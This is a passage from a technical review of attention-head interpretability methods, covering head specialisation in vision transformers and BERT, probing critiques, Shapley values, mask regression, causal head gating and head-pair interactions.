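The paper also describes a node as narrowing the 100 labels down to those in its cluster, with negligible noise. That seems too generous for a single node. By the paper's approximation, the clusters in an average block-7 table cover about 42 cells, about a tenth as many as the 417 marked cells outside them. The signal stands out only when many nodes are combined, because the noise is spread over nearly 10,000 cells.

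The clusters contain useful information about the final layer's weights. Using a threshold of 0.4, Koresh and colleagues kept only each node's weights to the labels on its diagonal, an average of 5.6 out of 100 weights per node. After brief retraining, accuracy was about 77 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent when they deleted a similar share of weights at random.

These block-level tables describe the whole running sum, which contains far more than the latest attention step's output. In block 7, the existing sum was about eight times as large as what the attention step added. To study the heads themselves, the researchers had to attach the new classifier somewhere else.

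### Labels divided among four heads

Koresh and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the output of the attention heads, before the output matrix mixes the heads and the result joins the running sum. In block 7, this classifier reached 78.6 per cent accuracy. Nodes 1 to 64 of the output belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. They counted how often each label appeared in the clusters of each head's 64 nodes, and assigned a label to a head if it appeared there at least twice as often as in any other head.

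They repeated this with a similar model trained on Flowers-102, a collection of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The numbers of labels assigned to each head are:

| Dataset and block | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, block 6 | 4 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100, block 7 | 23 | 15 | 15 | 21 | 74 |
| Flowers-102, block 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Flowers-102, block 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
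| Flowers-102, block 6 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 50 |
| Flowers-102, block 7 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 68 |

(For the largest head in block 6 of the CIFAR-100 model, the paper's text gives 23 labels. The table's 26 is the figure that fits the total of 39.)

Koresh and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics. The four heads start out interchangeable, and training makes them different even though nothing assigns particular labels to particular heads.

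Some labels would pass the test by chance, and the paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many. At the attention output of block 7, a node has about 4.1 diagonal cells in clusters, so each label appears about 10 or 11 times across the 256 nodes. If these appearances fell on the four heads at random, one head would have at least twice as many as any other for roughly a fifth of the labels. The observed count is far higher, at 74 of 100, so the division in block 7 is probably real. In block 6, only the head with 26 labels stands out. The other three have four or five labels each, which is about what chance would produce if labels appear about as often there.

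The result for block 7 also doesn't depend much on the factor of two, because around 70 labels have a dominant head for any required ratio between 1.5 and 2.5. When the researchers kept only one head and measured accuracy on the test images, each head was consistently more accurate than the other three on the labels assigned to it. This check matters more than the first because it doesn't involve clusters. In a few exceptions, a head classified a label fairly well although the label rarely appeared in its clusters. Koresh and colleagues attribute these to the threshold, which discards weaker cells, and the normalisation, which hides how strongly each node contributes.

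The labels assigned to a head also tend to be related. CIFAR-100 groups its labels into 20 superclasses of five, such as five kinds of tree. The 23 labels of head 1 in block 7 include two complete superclasses. In 50,000 random draws of 25 labels, the average was 0.015 complete superclasses per draw. Head 3 has four of the five labels in each of two superclasses, while random sets of 15 labels had an average of 0.03 such superclasses.

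However, random sets of labels are not quite the right comparison, because a single node often responds to several similar labels, as the node in the example above did to cats and foxes. Similar labels would therefore tend to end up in the same head even if one assigned the 256 nodes to four heads at random. Shuffling the nodes between heads and repeating the count would show how much of the superclass pattern is due to the heads.

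In the full model, labels with a dominant head in block 7 had an average accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the remaining labels. For block 6, the figures were 0.836 and 0.79. Koresh and colleagues conclude that the division of labels improves accuracy. It is just as plausible that higher accuracy produces the division, since a label that is easy to recognise should produce stronger and cleaner clusters wherever one measures them. A better test would change the division and then measure accuracy. The researchers mention preliminary training runs that did this by favouring certain labels in each head. This strengthened the division and, they write, "might even increase accuracy", but they give no figures.

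In a similar model trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, no head dominated any label. Koresh and colleagues suggest that each head can handle many more than three labels, so ten labels don't need to be divided among four heads.

### More heads and more overlap

Four heads are few by current standards. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the division persists with more heads. They kept all of a head's nodes active at once and made one table per head, which measures the division more directly than counting clusters node by node.

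These tables are much cleaner. In block 7 of the four-head model, an average head had 37.5 marked diagonal cells, nearly all in clusters of size 1, and only 12.5 noise cells. Across the four heads, each label therefore appeared 37.5 · 4 / 100 = 1.5 times and an average noise cell 12.5 · 4 / 10,000 = 0.005 times. The ratio was 277, compared with 14 in block 1. (Another table in the paper gives 14.8 for the same block-7 counts, apparently because it rounds the noise up to 0.1.)

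The ratio depends heavily on the size of the unit measured, so 277 can't be compared with the 3.28 above. For single nodes at the attention output of block 7, Koresh and colleagues report about 4.1 diagonal cells and 137 noise cells, which gives a ratio of only about 3. The 277 is higher because it comes from adding up 64 nodes before applying the threshold. The nodes' diagonal cells reinforce one another, while much of the noise cancels.

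Gross and colleagues then trained versions of the model with 8, 16 and 32 heads in the last block. The block's total width stayed at 256, so each head was smaller when there were more of them.

| Heads in block 7 | Nodes per head | Labels per head | Appearances of each label across all heads | Ratio | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 277.2 | 0.809 |
| 8 | 32 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 246.8 | 0.806 |
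| 16 | 16 | 18.0 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 0.810 |
| 32 | 8 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 0.807 |

With 32 heads, each head still recognises only a minority of the labels, but these sets overlap, and each label appears in about five of them. Gross and colleagues conclude that a layer with many heads "does not rely on symmetry breaking".

The ratio fell by a factor of 26 while accuracy stayed near 0.81, so the ratio does not measure how well the layer classifies. Gross and colleagues say accuracy held steady because having more heads makes up for the extra noise. But the ratio already counts signal and noise over all the heads, so it should have reflected that benefit. A simpler explanation is that the new classifier is linear. Its logits are the sum of the heads' contributions, and dividing the same 256 entries into smaller groups makes each group noisier without making the sum any worse.

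The count of specialised labels is meaningful only together with the threshold and the unit, head or node, that produced it. At a threshold of 0.3, the four heads average 37.5 labels each, which makes 150 assignments for 100 labels, so even the heads overlap. At 0.6, the single-head tables and the node-by-node tables of the same head gave nearly the same division of labels, but Gross and colleagues say that this agreement "depends critically on careful tuning of the threshold". For single nodes, Koresh and colleagues found similar results at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, but above that range the ratio no longer rose consistently from block to block.

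### Tokens and relations in BERT

Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, extended the method to text. They trained a BERT model with six layers of 12 heads on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs to predict masked words, so its classes are the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. They froze the model up to the attention heads of the last layer and trained a new classifier on those heads' output. They then kept some of the classifier's inputs and silenced the rest.

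The tables differ from those for images. Each cell counts how often the classifier chose token j when the masked token was i, so there is no threshold. A head recognises a token if it yields the right prediction at least once. The averages for different numbers of heads were:

| Heads kept | Tokens recognised | Average accuracy on these tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
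| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

Rosner and colleagues see symmetry breaking here because each head recognises only part of the vocabulary, but the parts overlap a lot. Separately, the 12 heads recognised 13,243 different tokens. At 3,507 tokens per head, they made about 42,000 recognitions in total, or roughly three per recognised token. Together, the heads recognised about 10,000 more tokens than they did separately, so many correct predictions require adding up several heads.

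Counting a token as recognised after one correct prediction is also a low bar, since a classifier that always answered "the" would recognise "the" every time. With a single node active, the classifier recognised 3.7 tokens on average, with 40.5 per cent accuracy on those tokens. But nearly all its predictions were one of these few tokens, and only about 3 per cent of those predictions were correct.

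One of the paper's own comparisons raises a more serious problem for the claim about heads. When Rosner and colleagues kept 64 nodes, taking them all from one head or at random from all twelve made almost no difference. If the nodes of a head cooperated on a particular set of tokens, they should do noticeably better on those tokens than a random mixture. At least in this model, the measurements give little reason to treat the head as the unit that specialises. The image studies would benefit from the same comparison.

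Rosner and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on FewRel, a dataset of sentences that each express one of 64 relations. A single node recognised about 4.5 relations, and 64 nodes recognised about 62. A single node recognises so few largely because of geometry. With one active input x, the logit of label j is a straight line, w(j) · x + b(j), and the classifier picks the label whose line is highest at x. Most of the 64 lines are never the highest at any x, so the classifier can't pick their labels.

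The researchers counted the labels that can win and found that single nodes came very close to this maximum. The maximum was similar for a fine-tuned network and a randomly initialised one, so training is not what limits a node to a few labels. Training still made a difference, since the random network predicted only about two labels however many nodes the researchers kept. Rosner and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one architecture, one small training set and one classification task.

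### Why heads come to differ

Theory gives some reasons to expect differences between heads. Rosner and colleagues note that if all the heads in a layer started with the same weights and training involved no randomness, they would receive the same updates and remain identical. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. Early in training, all heads align with the average signal. Small differences from random starting weights or the random choice of examples then grow, and the heads align with separate features of the signal. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) shows that as the dataset grows, heads learn the strongest feature first and weaker ones later, each beyond its own critical amount of data. With too little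 data and only a weak penalty on large weights, heads can also differ just because they fit chance patterns in the sample, without learning distinct features, so differences between heads are not by themselves evidence of useful specialisation. In a small BERT model, heads that track grammatical relations also emerged sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, although this doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work. Head size may matter too, since *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) shows that a head with too few dimensions can do best by treating equivalent inputs differently. None of these simplified tasks involves sorting inputs into classes, so they make a division of labels between heads plausible but don't predict one.

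### Does the model use what the new classifier finds?

The main objection to the method is that the new classifier in its second step, like the tuned lens, can rely on information that the model's own later layers ignore. Such a table therefore shows which labels a head's output could support, and a head can seem to specialize in labels it contributes little to in the real model.

Researchers call such a classifier a probe, and others have raised this objection before. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, with models whose task did not. Probes performed about equally well on both.

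In the CIFAR-100 model, much of the label information that the new classifier picks up could be left over from earlier layers, a possibility that Barez and colleagues raise for probes in general. A new classifier reaches 79.7 per cent accuracy when attached after block 6 and 78.6 per cent when attached to the attention heads of block 7. Those heads take their input from block 6, so most of the label information in them was already in that input. Being able to read a label easily from head 1 therefore doesn't show that head 1 adds anything to the label's logit.

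In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe uses with those the model's answer is sensitive to. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and examined a probe in one of its middle layers. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few learned features. They ranked these features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, then by how sensitive the model's margin between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

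They then removed the features that ranked high on both lists from the model, which changed 13 to 27 per cent of its answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed 1 per cent. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. So a probe's weights give some indication of what the model uses, but a poor one. The tables from Kanter's group depend directly on such weights.

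There are two ways to check the division of labels in the image model. One is to rebuild the tables for block 7 by passing each head's output through the model's original output matrix and classifier. This would miss only what the last feedforward block does with the heads' output and the effect on normalisation. The other is to mask each head in the intact model. If head 1 specialises in its 23 labels, removing it should lower their margins more than those of the other 77, and more than removing head 2, 3 or 4 would. In their head experiments, all three papers silenced only the inputs of the new classifier, so neither check has a result yet.

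An experiment on grammar suggests that the outcome is not guaranteed. Earlier work had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend to a noun other than the subject. In "The flower by the bed is", for example, they could attend only to "bed". If the model depended on these heads to find the subject, it should prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word.

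Timkey and Linzen scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches a sentence with only the true subject and 0 matches a sentence with only the other noun. On 46 usable sentences, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. When they repeated the experiment with random sets of four other heads, a random set had the larger effect on this score in 12.3 per cent of statistical resamples, too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, which compared the model's predictions for all possible next words, the figure was 3.5 per cent, which weakly supports a special role. The sample is small and GPT-2 is an old model, but the heads' specialisation was visible in the attention weights without any new classifier. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network.

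## Scoring heads by masking many at once

Removing one head measures its effect while all the others are active, and keeping one head measures what it can do alone. The two measurements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Suppose heads P and Q carry the same cat signal, so the cat-minus-dog margin is 2 if at least one of them is active and 0 if neither is. Removing only P leaves the margin at 2, but if Q is already masked, removing P lowers the margin from 2 to 0.

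The toy classifier has the reverse problem. Removing A1 lowered the margin by 1.8, but 1.3 of that drop came through A2. Removing A1 lowers the margin by only 0.5 when A2 is already masked.

A head therefore has a separate effect for every combination of the other heads. ViT-Base has 2¹⁴³ such combinations, about 10⁴³. Shapley values and regression average over a sample of them, while learned-gate methods search for one that works well.

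### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the n heads, and v(S) is the model's score when only the heads in the set S are active:

φ(h) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {h}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over all sets S of heads that don't contain h, and |S| is the number of heads in S. The value equals the average change in the score when h is switched on, taken over every order in which the heads can be switched on one at a time.

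With two heads there are only two orders. If B1 and B2 in the toy classifier stay active throughout, the margin is −0.5 without A1 and A2, 0.0 with A1 alone, 0.2 with A2 alone and 2.0 with both:

| Order | Gain from A1 | Gain from A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 first | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A2 first | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The two values add up to 2.5, the rise from −0.5 to 2.0. Single removals count the shared 1.3 twice, for a total of 3.8, whereas the Shapley values give each head half of it. This even split is a convention and doesn't show that A1 feeds A2 rather than the reverse. P and Q each get a value of 1, the average of the 2 each adds if it is switched on first and the 0 it adds if it is switched on second.

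Exact computation is feasible only for a few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of one head among its query, key and value, which takes 2³ = 8 combinations. For 144 heads, researchers have to sample random orders instead. Each order takes about 145 runs per image and yields one gain per head. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. They fine-tuned the model only on English examples of XNLI, a task in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it in 15 languages. Their v was accuracy on 512 examples in one language, so each language had its own scores. They wanted a signed score, which Michel and colleagues' gradient-based estimate does not give.

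Two shortcuts reduced the computation. The first cut each random order short once fewer than half of the heads remained active, and the second stopped sampling a head as soon as it was unlikely to be harmful. With the first shortcut, the scores cover only settings in which most heads are active, and they no longer add up to the model's total gain in accuracy. Even so, the estimates took about a hundred times as much computation as the gradient method, and several days on a single GPU.

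Held and Yang then removed the heads with reliably negative values, between four and nine per language. XNLI accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it in every language except Swahili. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, accuracy improved in 6 of 13 languages, and the others had no heads to remove. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2 to 62.6 per cent. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3 per cent, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend much on which heads were removed.

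One head in layer 6 had a positive XNLI value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. An average over all languages would have made the head look harmful. The same could happen to a head that supports one class and opposes most others.

The relevance of a Shapley value depends on the value function v used to compute it. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes an approximate Shapley value from how varied the heads' attention patterns are, without using the model's output, so a head could score highly even if it adds nothing to any logit.

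### Regression on random masks

Another approach is to mask many random sets of heads and fit a linear model that predicts the score from which heads were active:

score ≈ b + Σ θ(h) · x(h)

Here x(h) is 1 if head h is active and 0 if it is masked, and the coefficient θ(h) estimates how much the head adds to the score on average when other heads are masked at random. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed this method for network components in general. Their score was the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters by masking new random sets of 5 per cent of the filters. The predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing one filter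 at a time.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in ten vision-language models. The models had to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and the researchers used 200 photographs that each model named correctly. They masked only the part of a head that brings in image information, by replacing the keys and values of the image tokens with averages from 100 other images, so a masked head could still move information between text tokens.

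When heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B were removed one at a time, in 80 per cent of cases no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit difference. These results alone might suggest that no head mattered much for naming the object.

For the regression, Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 random masks for every image, each covering 75 per cent of the heads. They scored each mask by the logit of the correct word minus the average logit of the vocabulary, rescaled to 0 with all heads masked and 1 with none masked. They fitted the linear model on 80 per cent of the masks, with a penalty on large coefficients, and tested it on the rest. Although the linear model ignores every dependence between heads, it explained between 77 and 92 per cent of the variance, depending on the vision-language model.

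They used two measures to check that the coefficients picked out the right heads. Faithfulness is the score when only the selected heads are active, and completeness is the score when only those heads are masked, so a good selection gives high faithfulness and low completeness. They added heads in order of their coefficients and counted how many it took to get faithfulness above 0.8 and how many to get completeness below 0.2. The regression needed fewer heads for both than ranking by single removals, ranking by attention to the image, or a random order.

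The regression has an advantage over single removals in the faithfulness test because both the test and the regression mask most of the model. The completeness test starts from the intact model, so its result is more convincing. Reaching the completeness target also took many more heads than reaching the faithfulness target, especially in larger models. P and Q show why, since P alone can produce the full margin, but both must be masked to eliminate it.

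The coefficients depend on the share of heads masked. For the examples above, an ideal regression would give these values:

| Head | Single removal | Regression, 5% masked | Regression, 75% masked | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (Q can replace it) | 0.0 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| A1 (works partly through A2) | 1.8 | 1.74 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| A2 (depends partly on A1) | 2.0 | 1.94 | 1.03 | 1.35 |

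Heavy masking usually removes a head's substitutes and partners, so it exposes heads that have substitutes but understates heads that need a partner. The Shapley value in effect gives equal weight to every share of heads masked, from 0 to 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that masking more than half of the heads gave the shortest lists of important heads, which suggests that substitutes matter a lot in this task. But coefficients fitted with three quarters of the heads masked may not predict what happens when only one or two are missing. In one classifier that Shah and colleagues tested, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they masked 15 per cent of the components instead of the 10 per cent used for fitting.

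The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and their coefficients had no clear relation to how strongly they attended to the image. Images of the same object tended to have similar coefficients, even when the object's size and position varied, and so did images of related objects. This was also true of sketches and clip art. Some heads mattered for nearly every image and others only for certain objects. A head that mattered for many images could still produce different content for each. Kim and colleagues projected head outputs onto the vocabulary and found that one head in layer 20 favoured "dog" for a picture of a dog, and "bread" and "cookies" for one of a doughnut.

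The method is expensive. One image took about 0.81 hours on a single GPU, so 200 images took around 160 hours.

### One gate per head, fitted twice

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, searched for a good combination of heads instead of averaging over random ones. Like Voita and colleagues, they gave each head a gate G between 0 and 1, but they froze the model and trained only the gates, with the objective

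L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ · Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum runs over prompts x and their correct continuations y, so it is small when the gated model predicts the right text. The second runs over all heads. σ⁻¹(G) = log( G / (1 − G) ) increases with G, and the researchers cap it so that this term can't outweigh the first. Minimising L pushes gates towards 1 when λ is positive and towards 0 when λ is negative.

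Without this pressure, an open gate would be ambiguous. The head might help with the task, or it might make no difference, in which case nothing would move its gate from wherever it started. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted the gates first with λ = 0. From that common starting point they fitted them once with pressure to open, which gives G⁺, and once with pressure to close, which gives G⁻. The two results define three scores:

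| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the head helps with the task | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering: the head harms the task | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: the head makes little difference | high | low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.86 for irrelevance. (The running text of the paper gives irrelevance as G⁻ · (1 − G⁺), which would be only 0.005 for this head. The formula in the paper's own table, used here, is the one that fits the definition.)

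They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. With a score of at least 0.5 as the threshold, on average 63.0 per cent of heads were irrelevant to syntax and 64.6 per cent to common sense. Only 39.0 per cent were irrelevant to mathematics, where 52.6 per cent were facilitating. Mathematical answers need several steps of reasoning and correct notation, so they plausibly draw on more heads.

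As a check, Nam and colleagues opened and closed individual gates in order of their scores. Closing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, closing interfering heads made it more likely, and closing irrelevant heads changed little. They set all the other gates to their G⁺ values for this test, so it confirms the heads' roles only within the combination that the fit found. A head could still behave differently in the intact model.

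*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a related method that fixes the number of heads, k, in advance. It trains a mask to select k heads that together change whether a model reports a position in its input. The selected sets, 2.8 to 4.2 per cent of all heads, had larger effects than random sets of the same size from the same layers.

### Heads that change role between fits

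Nam and colleagues repeated every fit with ten random seeds, and the roles often changed. Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, but few did so in every seed. The table gives the range across the four models, as a percentage of heads:

| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one |
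|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

For syntax, the two "at least one" columns add up to more than 100 per cent in each model, so at least 19 to 29 per cent of the heads, depending on the model, must have had both roles. A head can get both roles in the same fit only if its gate is more open under pressure to close than under pressure to open, which Nam and colleagues describe as rare. So most of these heads must have helped in one fit and interfered in another.

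With ten seeds, each head has ten chances to cross the threshold, which inflates the "at least one" figures. In a single fit, about 26 per cent of heads were facilitating for syntax. If that share were picked at random in each fit, about 95 per cent of heads would be facilitating in at least one fit and practically none in all ten. The actual figures, around 70 per cent and 1 per cent, show some consistency but are closer to random choice than to fixed roles.

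Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping combinations of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which combination the fit finds. For example, pressure to close gates would leave either P or Q open and close the other, and the random seed could determine which. Some of the variation might also come from imperfect optimisation. Comparing how well the gated models from different seeds perform would help to separate these explanations, because combinations are real alternatives only if they perform equally well.

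A single fit is a poor basis for a map because the scores vary between fits, but the scores are still useful. Nam and colleagues took each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits and found that heads identified by other methods scored significantly higher than the rest. For a map, the share of seeds in which a head has each role would be more informative than the highest score, because it distinguishes a head that is always needed for the task from one that can help but isn't always needed.

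Averaging seems to give steadier results. Held and Yang found the same set of harmful heads in three runs. However, they removed only heads whose values were reliably negative, and three is a small number of runs.

### From task scores to a column for one class

These studies all score heads by their effect on tasks or answers, and none produces a head-by-class map. Held and Yang measured accuracy over all three answers to their question, Kim and colleagues measured the logit of the object in each picture, and Nam and colleagues measured the probability of the correct text. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which uses the same gates and roles, is about overconfident errors.

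Restricting the data and the score to one class would give a column of the map. For "cat", the score could be

v(S) = average over cat photographs of [ cat logit − rival logit ], with only the heads in S active

One can put this v directly into the Shapley formula. For the regression, one would fit the coefficients to the cat margin separately for each cat photograph, then average the coefficients across photographs. With 10,000 masks for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this would take 500 million runs, about 70 times as many as removing one head at a time. Spreading 10,000 masks over the 50 images of a class and fitting one regression per class would cut the total to 10 million runs, but it would hide how much a head's effect varies between images.

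Shah and colleagues came closest to such a column, but with filters instead of heads. For each filter, they averaged the coefficients over images of chain-link fences and over other images, then divided the difference by its standard error. Masking the eight filters with the highest values reduced accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Without subtracting the average for other images, the list would also include filters that matter for every class.

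The objective for gates could use the class in place of the correct text, giving −log P(cat | x, G) over cat photographs. But this would also reward heads that raise the probability of "cat" on every photograph, so the data must include other animals.

Nam and colleagues' contrastive version of the method suggests one way to do this. It trains a single set of gates to keep performance on one dataset and destroy it on another:

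L = L(data to keep) − L(data to forget)

(Taken literally, the terms with λ cancel in this subtraction, so the formula is probably shorthand.) They used the method to separate following a written instruction from working out a task from examples. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals and the gates were meant to preserve the ability to learn from examples, accuracy fell only from 98 to 92 per cent with examples but from 98 to 0 with instructions. When the gates were meant to preserve instruction following instead, the separation was much less clean, because accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98 to 21 per cent. With dog photographs to keep and cat photographs to forget, the same procedure would look for heads that the model needs to predict "cat" but not "dog".

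The other option is to change the target. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the probability of the correct text with a margin between answering a question and declining with a phrase such as "I don't know". They trained gates on the heads and feedforward blocks of ten language models to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They counted a component as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together these made up 5.2 per cent of components in the median model. Unlike the roles in the Llama 3 study, these roles were generally stable across random starts, perhaps because a single decision leaves fewer alternative solutions than a whole task.

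The labels can be wrong about direction. Nguyen and colleagues note that the fit responds to the difference between a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, not to their sign. Suppose a component adds −1 to the margin on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes towards abstaining, but the fit keeps it open because it helps to separate the two kinds, so it counts as promoting an answer. The removal test is consistent with this explanation. Masking the components labelled as promoting answers switched 31.7 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent the other way.

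Training the gates on both cats and dogs would leave the same ambiguity. The selected heads would be those that help to tell the two apart, including some that lower the cat margin on every photograph but lower it more on dogs. One would still have to measure each head's effect on the margin separately for photographs of each class to fill in the sign of a cell.

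## How heads in different layers strengthen, cancel or replace each other

A head's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct contribution, depending on how later layers respond to its output. In the toy classifier, A1 has a total effect of 1.8 but a direct contribution of 0.5, because A2 uses A1's output.

Later layers can also counteract an earlier head. Suppose head M adds 2 to the margin and a later head N subtracts half of whatever M adds, leaving a margin of 1. Removing M lowers the margin by only 1, because N then has nothing to subtract. M's total effect is half its direct contribution, even though no other head replaces it.

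### A number for each pair

To measure how much two heads depend on each other, one can run the model with both heads active, with each one alone and with neither:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Here v is the margin, and all other heads stay active. The result is zero if the effects of the two heads simply add up. The toy pair A1 and A2, the pair P and Q from the discussion of joint masking, and the pair M and N give these values:

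| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 (A2 builds on A1) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| P and Q (either one is enough) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| M and N (N halves what M adds) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The interaction is also how much one head's effect changes when the other is masked. For A1 and A2, it equals the 1.3 that Shapley values split evenly between the two heads.

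A positive value means that the heads strengthen each other. A negative value can come from either a backup head such as Q or an opposing head such as N. We can distinguish the two by removing each head on its own. Removing Q leaves the margin at 2.0, while removing N raises it from 1.0 to 2.0.

For one head to replace another, something later in the model has to respond when the first head's signal is missing. For example, Q could be in a later layer than P and write its signal only when P's is missing. Two heads with the same output do not necessarily form such a backup pair. If P and Q were both in the last layer and each wrote +2 to the margin, their contributions would sum to +4 in the residual stream, and removing either head would lower the margin by 2. Their interaction would be zero, apart from effects through the last feedforward block and the normalisation. Similar attention patterns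 are therefore weak evidence that two heads can replace each other.

### Papers that reverse the sign

Some papers remove both components and subtract the two single drops from the joint drop. This gives the same quantity with the opposite sign:

[v(both) − v(neither)] − [v(both) − v(second only)] − [v(both) − v(first only)] = −interaction

For A1 and A2, the joint drop is 2.5 and the single drops are 1.8 and 2.0, so the result is −1.3. For P and Q, the joint drop is 2 and both single drops are 0, so the result is +2. In this version, a positive value indicates a backup pair.

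Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, use this reversed version but describe a negative value as redundancy. They studied how language models trained further on medical material answer multiple-choice questions. Their score is the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. They first looked for "anchors", columns of the feedforward blocks' output matrices that support this margin, by setting every entry in a column to the column's average size, keeping its sign, and measuring how far the margin fell. They then removed attention heads, anchors, or both, so the experiment pairs heads with parts of feedforward blocks, not with other heads.

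The clearest result comes from AlphaMed-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the heads lowered its margin by 5.557, removing the anchors lowered it by 2.071, and removing both lowered it by 5.822. The joint drop is 1.806 smaller than the sum of the two separate drops, which Shreyas and colleagues describe as pronounced redundancy between heads and anchors.

With the heads already gone, removing the anchors lowered the margin by only 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265, about an eighth of the drop with the heads in place. This is the expected result if the anchors process information that the heads supply. If the two backed each other up, removing the heads would have made the anchors more important, so "redundancy" is the wrong reading if it means that one part can do the other's work. The two do overlap in that they lie on the same route, like A1 and A2. A floor effect is an unlikely explanation,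 because the paper's other figures imply an intact margin of about 28, far larger than the drop from either removal.

The measurement is still weak evidence. Shreyas and colleagues made it only once per model, and they do not interpret the values for the other five models, which range from −0.360 to +0.248.

Another experiment in the paper, on a different model, MedGemma, suggests that anchors can replace each other. Altering the top-ranked anchor lowered the margin by 0.036, and altering the top eight together lowered it by 0.432, which is more than the 0.288 that eight separate drops of 0.036 would add up to. If the top-ranked anchor is the strongest, the others partly make up for it when it alone is altered.

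The sign is also unclear in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026), which measures statistical dependence between heads in the same layer without masking any. Its general formula and its formula for pairs have opposite signs. Bouchaffra interprets negative values for three heads as redundancy, but the general formula would give three identical heads a positive value.

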